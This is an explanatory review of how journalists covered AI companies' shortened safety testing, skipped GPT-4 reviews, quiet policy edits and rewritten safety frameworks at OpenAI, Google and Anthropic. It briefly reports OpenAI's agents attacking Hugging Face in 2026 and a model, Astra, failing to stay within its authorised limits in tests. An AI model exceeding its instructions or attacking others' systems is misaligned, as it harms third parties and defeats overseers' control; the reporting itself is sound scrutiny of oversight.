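The automation argument is reasonable for tests with fixed questions, such as whether a model refuses a known set of harmful requests. More computers finish those tests sooner with no loss of quality. The argument is much weaker for testers looking for new ways to misuse the model, because they use each failed attempt to decide what to try next. Faster measurement also doesn't give engineers more time to fix what the tests reveal. OpenAI could support its case by publishing how many hours experts spent on each model. Outside evaluators could provide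 some of the evidence by stating how many days they had, which version they tested and which tools they could use. Those statements are better evidence than an anonymous tester's recollection because the evaluators sign them and readers can compare them with the system card.

### Missing approvals and the release in India

Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026 focused less on how long OpenAI tested its models than on reviews that were skipped or that Altman allegedly described inaccurately. They had unusually good documents, including memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there, according to Tech Brew. But Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes cannot be evidence about GPT-4, which came two years later.

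A joint board run by OpenAI and its partner Microsoft was responsible for the reviews. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that trigger a review of models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment".

In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Helen Toner, one of the directors who later dismissed him, learned afterwards that it had approved only one. The piece summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, who reported the story a year before the New Yorker did. The two publications may well have shared some sources, so the New Yorker's account does not necessarily confirm Hagey's. The joint board's records would show what it approved, but not whether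 Altman lied or was misinformed.

The claim about India has stronger support because Microsoft has admitted the central fact. In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested it on users in India in a new version of its Bing search engine, and the joint board had not yet approved it. It took about a year and a half for this to come out:

- In February 2023 Fortune (2023) noted that users in India appeared to have met Microsoft's chatbot months before its troubling conversation with a New York Times columnist made it famous.
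- The same month Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be accurate for 2020, but it left out GPT-4.
- In June 2024 The New York Times published a former OpenAI employee's account of the test. Microsoft first denied the account and then reversed itself, as Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman two months later.

Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, dates Microsoft's admission almost two years too late, placing it after the New Yorker article. The correct date affects how one weighs later evidence, because when Rosie Campbell described the episode under oath in May 2026, she was repeating something Microsoft had long since conceded.

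Farrow and Marantz added a named witness and an account of how the directors found out. In the passage that thezvi quotes, an employee stopped the director Tasha McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored". The passage contains no reply from Altman, and it calls the product an early version of ChatGPT, while the other accounts identify the model as GPT-4.

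It is still unclear how much OpenAI is to blame. In *OpenAI #12*, a summary of Hagey's article, the same blogger, Zvi, wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. But Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If Madhyamam is right, OpenAI's failure was that Altman didn't tell the board that was supposed to oversee him, which is serious but different from waiving a safety review.

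Microsoft described the joint board to the British government in a document that AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023. It wrote that the companies had used the review process for several models, "including GPT-4". This could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 between the test in India and the public launch. But people in India had already used the model by then, and the review was supposed to come before its first release. Microsoft may not count a limited test as a release. The Financial Times's comparison treats GPT-4's six months of testing as the old standard, yet Microsoft gave the model to members of the public before the reviewers had finished.

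A third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had exempted the model from review. This claim was also not entirely new in 2026. Hagey had reported it a year earlier, along with the head lawyer's denial that he had said this, which Murati's evidence lacked. Zvi thinks Altman deserved to be fired but considers the decision not to send this model to the board "not crazy".

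Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the trial that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. But he was asking an expert on nonprofit boards what the assumed facts would mean if proved, not whether they were true.

### Shorter, worse or a broken promise

| Case | Was testing shorter? | Was it worse? | Did it break a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | One week, which OpenAI confirms, but with no earlier model to compare | Disputed, though reviewers had little time | No promise set a minimum length |
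| OpenAI models, 2025 | Days, against six months for GPT-4 | Sources say so, and OpenAI points to automation | Possibly the assurance of more time |
| GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | Nobody alleges this | Two of three allegedly lacked approval | Depends on the joint board's records |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Nobody alleges this | Users got the model before approval, as Microsoft admits | It bypassed the companies' own procedure |

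The Post compared its account of the testing with the commitments OpenAI made to the White House in 2023, and wrote that the company had promised to test new models "rigorously". The commitments set no minimum length for testing, so a week of it could comply even if it was inadequate. OpenAI says it did both the internal and the external tests they call for. The Preparedness Framework has more detailed rules, and whether OpenAI followed them depends on which version applied at the time.

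The India case comes closest to a clear breach, although it has nothing to do with the length of testing. An existing procedure required a review before release, but the release came first. There was no equally precise public promise. Warren and Trahan cite a March 2022 post in which OpenAI described risk analysis before deployment as part of its approach, but describing a normal practice is weaker than pledging always to follow it. They asked Altman to list every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and to explain who could veto a release and who could overrule that veto. Full answers would have been more useful than knowing how many days testing lasted.

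### Releases that OpenAI changed or shelved

If testing changes a launch, it is more than a formality. OpenAI's four-person safety panel, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the authority to halt a release, but that authority means little to outsiders unless they know whether the panel has ever used it.

In July 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with US officials in the weeks before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models. He named the commerce and treasury secretaries among the officials but did not say what the changes were (Fortune, 2026). They could have been new safeguards or changes to who got access and when. The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to negotiate over a launch, but it provides almost no information about the company's tests.

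In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gave up a release date because of a test result, the opposite of what the Post's sources said it did with GPT-4o. But the decision came only two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when releasing another model that exceeded its instructions would have been unusually damaging. It is good evidence of how OpenAI treated test results in the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence of what it would have done with a bad result in May 2024.

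## Finding unannounced changes to policies and principles

A reporter doesn't need an inside source to show that a company rewrote a published policy, whereas reporting on safety tests usually depends on testers who are willing to talk. Anyone can compare the old wording with the new, as long as somebody saved the old wording. The comparison proves only that the text changed. Finding out why the company changed it, and whether the new text allows anything the old text did not, takes more work.

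### How the comparison works

To find an unannounced change, reporters need dated copies of the page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit, stores copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine, but at irregular intervals. Automatic monitors save pages on a schedule. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, which began at the law clinic of the French university Sciences Po, checked 141 documents from 48 AI services twice a day between September 2023 and December 2025. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has tracked 56 documents from 12 services since November 2025. Some monitors are commercial, such as ConductAtlas (2026), which emails people the altered text on the day it changes.

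A reporter who has two copies of a policy can compare them with a diff, a program that marks every word added or deleted. A public code repository does this automatically for each new version and lets other people check the result.

The change must have happened between the last copy with the old wording and the first copy with the new. Checking twice a day narrows that window to about twelve hours, while comparing two annual filings leaves it a year wide. A narrow window matters most when a reporter wants to connect the change to an event, such as an election or a contract.

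Some companies keep a change log, a dated list of changes. If an entry describes an update but leaves out the most important edit, the reporter can ask about that edit. The last step is to ask the company why it made the change. Reporters and watchdog groups have used the same steps to find unlisted edits in safety frameworks.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 12 January, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited using the service to "harm yourself or others" and listed "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes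 the use of its AI systems* included screenshots of both versions.

The window is unusually narrow, and OpenAI's own log supports the date. In the copy kept by ConductAtlas, the entry for 10 January reads, "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." OpenAI therefore announced the rewrite but not the removal of the military ban. The Intercept fairly called the deletion "unannounced", while acknowledging that it was part of a major rewrite. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it.

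OpenAI gave The Intercept two explanations, the first of which was readability. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", partly because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Readability may explain much of the rewrite, but it doesn't explain this edit well, because the old text was already clear about military use. Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. He confirmed only that nobody, including the military, could use the technology for purposes such as developing weapons or injuring people.

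In a later email, Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission". He cited a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and said the update was meant to provide clarity "and the ability to have these discussions". Felix came close to admitting that the edit changed the substance of the policy, because OpenAI would not have needed a new policy to discuss work that the old one already allowed. The Intercept added a statement from OpenAI about military uses on 16 January, four days after publication. If that statement was the DARPA email, as seems likely, the article's first readers did not see the best evidence for its main claim.

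The difference is clearest for work that helps an army without directly hurting anyone, such as processing procurement orders, one of The Intercept's examples. The old policy seemed to forbid a soldier to use ChatGPT for this, although OpenAI could have argued that paperwork carries no high risk of physical harm. The new policy seems to permit it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not help to develop weapons, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, thought the new text emphasized obeying the law more than safety.

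All three experts quoted in the article were critical, and Suchman belonged to a group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons. A defender of military work might have said that the old ban was too broad because it seemed to rule out even defensive software. That argument would support the change without casting doubt on The Intercept's finding that OpenAI made it.

The change's practical effect is less clear. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. It also found custom chatbots on OpenAI's site that suggested US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. The new wording may partly have matched the policy to existing practice. The two later entries in OpenAI's log, from January and October 2025, do not mention a return of the ban.

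### Google's list of things it would not build

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone surveillance. One section listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that this promise set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

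By Tuesday 4 February 2025 that section was gone. Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the old page, and GigaLaw's *Google Drops Pledge Against Using AI for Weapons Development, Surveillance* points to a copy on the Wayback Machine. *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025) quotes TechCrunch's finding that the section was still online "as recently as last week". Google therefore removed it after Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January, as many reports pointed out. The timing suggests, but does not show, that the new administration was the reason.

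When Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, it published a blog post about its principles the same day. The post did not mention the old promises, as the French news agency AFP reported in Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) and TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) both describe the change as quiet, while EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from a privacy group that strongly objected to the change, says that Google "announced an overhaul". Each description is partly right, because Google announced the new principles but someone who read only the blog post would not have learned that the pledge had existed.

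The edit changed what Google may do under its own rules. The old section listed things the company would not build. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) compares it with the new text, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", a standard that a weapon could meet. When reporters asked about the removal, Google sent them the blog post, in which it argues that democracies should lead in AI development, and did not offer to restore the section.

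According to Love and colleagues, the old text ruled out technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Jersey Evening Post and SiliconANGLE quoted it without "overall", a small mistake that a word-by-word comparison should prevent. The omission makes the old promise look stricter than it was. A technology can cause some harm without causing harm overall, so the original wording had already left Google some room to weigh harms against benefits.

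### Anthropic's missing White House commitments

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed its July 2023 White House commitments from its website the previous week. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors company policies, had spotted the change. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reproduces part of the first version of the story, which reported that Anthropic had given no notice of the change and had not yet replied to TechCrunch.

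Anthropic replied several hours after publication. The company said it remained committed to the promises and would add a section on them "to prevent further confusion", according to the statement printed in All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a rewrite of TechCrunch's report. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote directly to The Midas Project that "This isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix.

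Anthropic had made the change without announcing it, so "quietly" was accurate. But readers of a headline about removing commitments can easily think that the company had withdrawn them. Anthropic had only deleted a web page's description of a promise it had made elsewhere, which did not cancel the promise. The Midas Project pointed out that the commitments had no time limit, which is true except that the companies said they intended to keep them only until regulation replaced them.

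Reporters still had good reason to ask about the missing commitments. They included research on bias and discrimination, which the new administration had little interest in, and a company that meant to abandon a promise might well delete it from its website first. But Anthropic left the Biden-era commitments on sexual abuse imagery in place, so it had not removed everything associated with Biden.

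It is unclear whether Anthropic deleted the text by accident. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) paraphrases Clark as saying that the removal was unintentional, but he doesn't say this in the words it quotes. The article also reports that the page's name had changed from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub", so the text may have been lost during a reorganisation.

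Anthropic had restored the commitments to the page by 28 August 2025, as the fourth of eight sets of voluntary commitments. An archived copy from Anthropic also contains them, but it doesn't help establish exactly when they returned. The copy is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", which is before the removal, yet it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work that Anthropic says it launched in February 2025. Someone must have edited the page after November without changing the date, so the copy could come from the last weeks before the removal or from some time after the restoration. Anthropic now offers an archived copy of the page for each half-year, which helps outsiders but would not by itself reveal text that was missing for a few weeks.

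### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI's non-profit parent has to describe its mission in a tax return every year. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, writes in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that he noticed the word "safely" was missing from the return for 2024. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, reduces the mission to one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

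Ebrahim compared the new wording with what OpenAI "used to say". For *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026), a programmer, copied the statement from each tax return since 2016 into a code repository and gave each version an artificial date, so that the revision history shows every edit in order.

| Tax years | Main change | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Original statement | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
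| 2018–2019 | Drops the aim of openly sharing plans and capabilities | The same |
| 2020 | Cuts "as a whole" after "humanity" | The same |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI itself | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "safely", plus the 2021 wording |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence | None |

The full series of statements shows errors in some of the coverage. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that "safely" had been in every previous filing. Her own list shows it only in the statements for 2022 and 2023, although every earlier version mentioned safe AI technology. The list also contains six versions, which makes five changes rather than six. These errors don't affect her main point, since the 2024 statement was the first with no reference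 to safety. But the first error makes "safely" look like a founding principle, when it was a recent addition. The 2024 edit also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016. That deletion seems at least as important, because the company was restructuring so that investors could own ordinary shares.

The tax return still mentions safety in the section on OpenAI's activities, which refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" and describes OpenAI's safety committee and alignment research. Nobody may have updated this text, or OpenAI may have seen the new mission as a shorter way to put the same aim. Gioino quotes an explanation from the company similar to the second reading, that it had "rephrased" the mission and that the new words "serve the same goal". The explanation doesn't mention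 the tax return or the word "safely".

The comparison can't settle whether the edit changed what OpenAI may legally do. Willison notes that the tax authority can use the mission statement to judge whether a non-profit deserves its tax exemption. OpenAI also tells the authority that its related organisations are "legally bound" to pursue the mission. Ebrahim fears that without an explicit reference to safety it will be hard to hold the boards accountable. But the statement on the form is meant to be brief, and the directors' duties depend mainly on the organisation's governing documents. A reporter would need to compare those too before concluding that the duties had changed. OpenAI did not flag the new wording in the return's mission section, and it had not restored the old wording when Gioino wrote in February 2026.

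### False alarms and missed changes

Monitors produce many alerts about changes that don't affect policy. In May 2026 ConductAtlas issued an alert that concerned only the language menu, which it labelled as technical. In July it logged a change to OpenAI's usage policy although the text before and after was identical, and said it had found no material change. A reporter who only counted the service's entries would greatly exaggerate how often OpenAI rewrites its rules.

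A company may also move text to another web address. A monitor that watches only the old address will record a deletion, so a reporter should search the rest of the site for a distinctive phrase from the missing text before writing that the company removed a promise. Even a real edit may change nothing important. In 2020, OpenAI replaced "We think" with "OpenAI believes" in its tax return. A diff marks that edit the same way it marks the removal of a safety pledge. To judge whether an edit matters, a reporter can think of a specific action and check whether each version allows it.

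Gaps between copies cause the opposite error, a missed change. Someone who compared the January 2025 version of Anthropic's page with the August 2025 version would find the White House commitments in both and not learn that they had been missing in between. More frequent copies reduce this risk, but they can't reveal a change in practice if the published text stays the same.

Researchers can look for some unannounced policy changes by testing the models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie et al., 2025) repeatedly checked which of more than 400 social issues led models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to refuse a request. It found evidence that this method can detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced. The tests show how a model behaves, which a policy page cannot, but they are weaker evidence of what the company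 intended. A model may start to refuse a topic because the company changed its rules or because a new round of training had an unplanned side effect.

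## Coverage of rewritten safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic usually announce rewrites of their safety frameworks, so reporters rarely need archived copies to learn that something has changed. Explaining what has changed in a long technical document, often within hours, is harder. OpenAI's April 2025 revision runs to 21 pages, including the company's own list of twelve changes. Such revisions loosened some rules while tightening others, but much of the coverage treated them as retreats. OpenAI left some of the loosening off its list.

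### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

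OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four ratings with two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so it needs them during development too. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had worked out the safeguards for a Critical model.

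OpenAI had a decent reason to drop the rating with safeguards. It had produced that rating by rerunning its tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed. A model that refuses test questions gets a low risk score even if a determined user could trick it into answering. OpenAI would instead assess each safeguard separately and write up the results in a new Safeguards Report. But the new standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, leaves more to the company's judgement than a maximum rating did.

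Between 2023 and 2025, the cybersecurity threshold became stricter and the threshold for AI that improves itself became looser. In 2023, one way for a model to count as critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, it was enough to do so in many well-protected critical systems, a threshold that is easier to reach and therefore stricter. For self-improvement, the 2023 threshold was fully autonomous AI research, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months.

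### The clause about rivals

Unlike the 2023 version, the 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the risk everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

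TechCrunch's headline, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), was accurate. TechCrunch then wrote that the change "reflects the increasing competitive pressures" on developers to release models quickly. This explanation may well be true, but it is TechCrunch's rather than OpenAI's. Briefly put a similar judgement in its headline, *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*.

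Fortune emphasised that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so (Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). This is a possible reading, because the framework's clause on rival releases covers Critical systems. But the clause lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards, and doesn't by itself cancel the separate rule that OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards for such a model.

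More seriously, the clause sets no fixed minimum. OpenAI has to be more careful than the rival that prompted the change, so the least careful developer determines how low the requirements can go. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

Another passage may matter more in practice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are good enough for any release, and the passage does not require a public acknowledgement. A rival's conduct could therefore influence a release decision even if OpenAI never invoked the widely reported clause.

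### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI defined high risk in persuasion as the ability to produce content as effective as a "country-wide change agent", which it thought could dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI evidently took the category seriously, because the first of its two examples of how the framework would hold back a release involved a high rating in persuasion.

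In 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework covered only risks that met five criteria, and it defined "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

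Fortune's headline was that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". This is fair in ordinary English but confusing in the context of the framework, which used "critical" for the top rating within each category, not for persuasion as a whole. OpenAI argued, without calling manipulation harmless, that many of the problems need solutions from society at large, and listed its support for state laws on labelling AI content.

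OpenAI's old rules barred it from selling a sufficiently persuasive model until safeguards had lowered the model's rating. The replacement measures limit how people may use a model and how it may behave, but they set no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must withhold it.

OpenAI later covered "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so this did not restore the old category. But the 2025 coverage is now out of date on which risks OpenAI's published frameworks address.

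### What OpenAI's change log left out

A former OpenAI employee objected in a post quoted by Briefly that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The employee said that OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised examples, can bring out abilities that a model otherwise doesn't show, including dangerous ones.

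The texts largely support the complaint. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, to find the worst case. In 2025 it said it would test a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and gave fine-tuning only as an example of what it should do "if the weights will be released". The nearest entry in the change log describes "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's abilities, but doesn't mention that a test had become optional for most models.

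But the former employee's sentence, as Briefly quotes it, is too broad if it means that OpenAI stopped testing all fine-tuned models. The framework still covers a release that lets customers fine-tune a model, if this makes the existing assessment outdated. It also covers updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability.

OpenAI seems to think that tests should match what an attacker could do, and someone who can reach a model only through OpenAI's website can't retrain it. This is sensible for ordinary misuse but weaker for theft, because a thief with the model's weights could fine-tune it at will. In 2023, OpenAI had based its decision about how strongly to protect a model's weights on the model's rating without safeguards.

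The list omits other changes between the two versions. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at a frequency OpenAI would choose. In 2025 it said it would work with outside evaluators if it decided a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It also dropped a promise to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it didn't claim that the list was complete. But the list includes the end of yearly safety drills, which seem less important than audits.

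The revision also gave automated tests a larger role, with slower expert "deep dives" to check them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* usefully connected the new framework to recent reports of shorter safety testing, which OpenAI had defended by pointing to automation.

### The rewrite after the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters it was rewriting the framework again. This time the coverage described OpenAI as becoming stricter, as in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Axios reported the story, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* relays much of its report. OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the existing framework, which dated largely from 2023. It said it would strengthen monitoring,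 add safeguards earlier in development and apply tougher ones when it scaled up the later stages of training.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, can suggest that the breach alone caused the rewrite. Constantin also attributed it to OpenAI's unreleased model Astra having come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI said that the attack was not the only reason. The two causes are hard to separate because both concerned what OpenAI's models could do to other people's computers.

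The announcement was more than a statement of intent, because OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Constantin estimated the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with affected work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

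In April 2025, reporters could read OpenAI's revised framework, and they mostly reported that it was looser. In August 2026, they had no new text to compare with the old one. The word "tighten" was based on OpenAI's account of rules it was still writing, and a company can add monitoring while relaxing some other requirement.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had crossed that threshold and linked to the April 2025 revision as the framework in force. The pauses show that OpenAI stopped some work, but reporters could reasonably ask whether it stopped everything the old rule covered. The answer depends on what happened to Astra during those weeks, not on how the company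 described the rewrite.

### Anthropic's security rule and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) assigns models to AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the third level, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed that level's security requirement so that it no longer covered protecting the model's weights against some insiders with access to the systems that handle them.

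The narrower rule can be defended on practical grounds, because stopping a trusted engineer is much harder than stopping an outsider. But the requirement was about to apply to a released model for the first time, and the edited text doesn't show whether the company had set the original standard too high or was unwilling to delay a launch.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on launch day. The post notes that TIME had published a story about the new safeguards that morning, taken it down and restored it three hours later, apparently because of a mix-up over time zones. TIME had interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, for the story. The episode suggests that Anthropic had briefed TIME in advance and agreed when the story would run. This common arrangement gives a reporter time to ask questions but lets the company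 choose the day.

### Version 3.0 of the RSP

TIME also had the exclusive on the biggest revision. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) dates TIME's story of the same title to 24 February 2026. Anthropic had been committed since 2023 to pausing if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its safety framework removed that commitment.

Kaplan told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes both explanations. Anthropic also argued that no company alone could contain the higher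 levels of risk.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports on what its models can do. It also separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. These additions make the company's plans easier to follow, but the old policy was meant to prevent Anthropic from going ahead without the required safeguards, whereas a company can miss a goal and still go ahead. For example, Anthropic had expressed "moderate confidence" that it would meet the red-teaming goal it completed in October 2026, and had not said that it would delay anything if it failed.

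### How outlets described the old promise

TIME got the company's reasoning on the record in an interview but still ran a blunt headline. Most of the other coverage relied on the same interview. PC Gamer, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* all quoted Kaplan's remark about competitors. The critical newsletter Tech Trenches also used it in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and Futurism quoted another part of the interview. Even hostile writers therefore worked from Anthropic's own explanation, so their agreement about the motive is not independent evidence of it.

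Accounts differed more over what Anthropic had promised. In the original text, as PC Gamer quotes it, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" under certain conditions. Several accounts described a stronger promise. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* gives one such version, from Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director.

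| Source | When Anthropic would have to stop |
|---|---|
| Original policy, in PC Gamer | If its scaling outstripped its ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures |
| AI Now Institute | If it believed that capabilities outstripped its ability to control the tools and ensure they were safe |
| Tech Trenches | If its models outran its ability to keep them safe |
| NDTV | Unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate |
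| Futurism | If it couldn't guarantee proper guardrails that met strict internal standards |
| Semafor | Unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe |

The original condition concerned Anthropic's compliance with procedures it had written itself. Semafor's version required certainty that a powerful model is safe, which no developer could have, so keeping that promise would have stopped almost all work. This makes the retreat look bigger than it was, but it also helps Anthropic, because dropping an impossible promise is easy to justify.

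Semafor's headline was the mildest, because "eases" suggests that the restriction still exists in a weaker form. The first sentence was much clearer, saying that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge". The item mentioned "more flexible responses" but not the roadmaps or reports, so readers didn't learn what Anthropic had offered instead. It did place the decision in a wider argument by reporting that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar doubts about slowing down alone.

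PC Gamer's headline was much harsher, but its article gave readers more information to judge by. It quoted the old commitment, reported that softer language such as "responsible development" and "risk management" had replaced explicit references to "pausing", and mentioned the new roadmaps and risk reports. The headline's phrase "basically pointless" is PC Gamer's own, though, and goes further than Kaplan's remark about competitors.

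NDTV linked the change to an ultimatum from Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, who had given Anthropic until that Friday to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its government contract. Readers needed to know about the deadline, but "amid" in the headline suggests a connection that the article doesn't establish. The Pentagon objected to limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models, while the promise to pause concerned whether Anthropic should train them at all. Anthropic's archive also dates its red-teaming goal to 19 February, five days before TIME's story, so at least part of the new policy existed by then.

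### Whether a promise that can change is a promise

Critics argue that a company which rewrites a rule when it becomes inconvenient was never committed to it. Tech Trenches makes this case well because it accepts that Anthropic's logic is sound and that the company hid nothing. It objects that the promise still "did not survive once it became a disadvantage". An Anthropic board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up with ropes he couldn't undo so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

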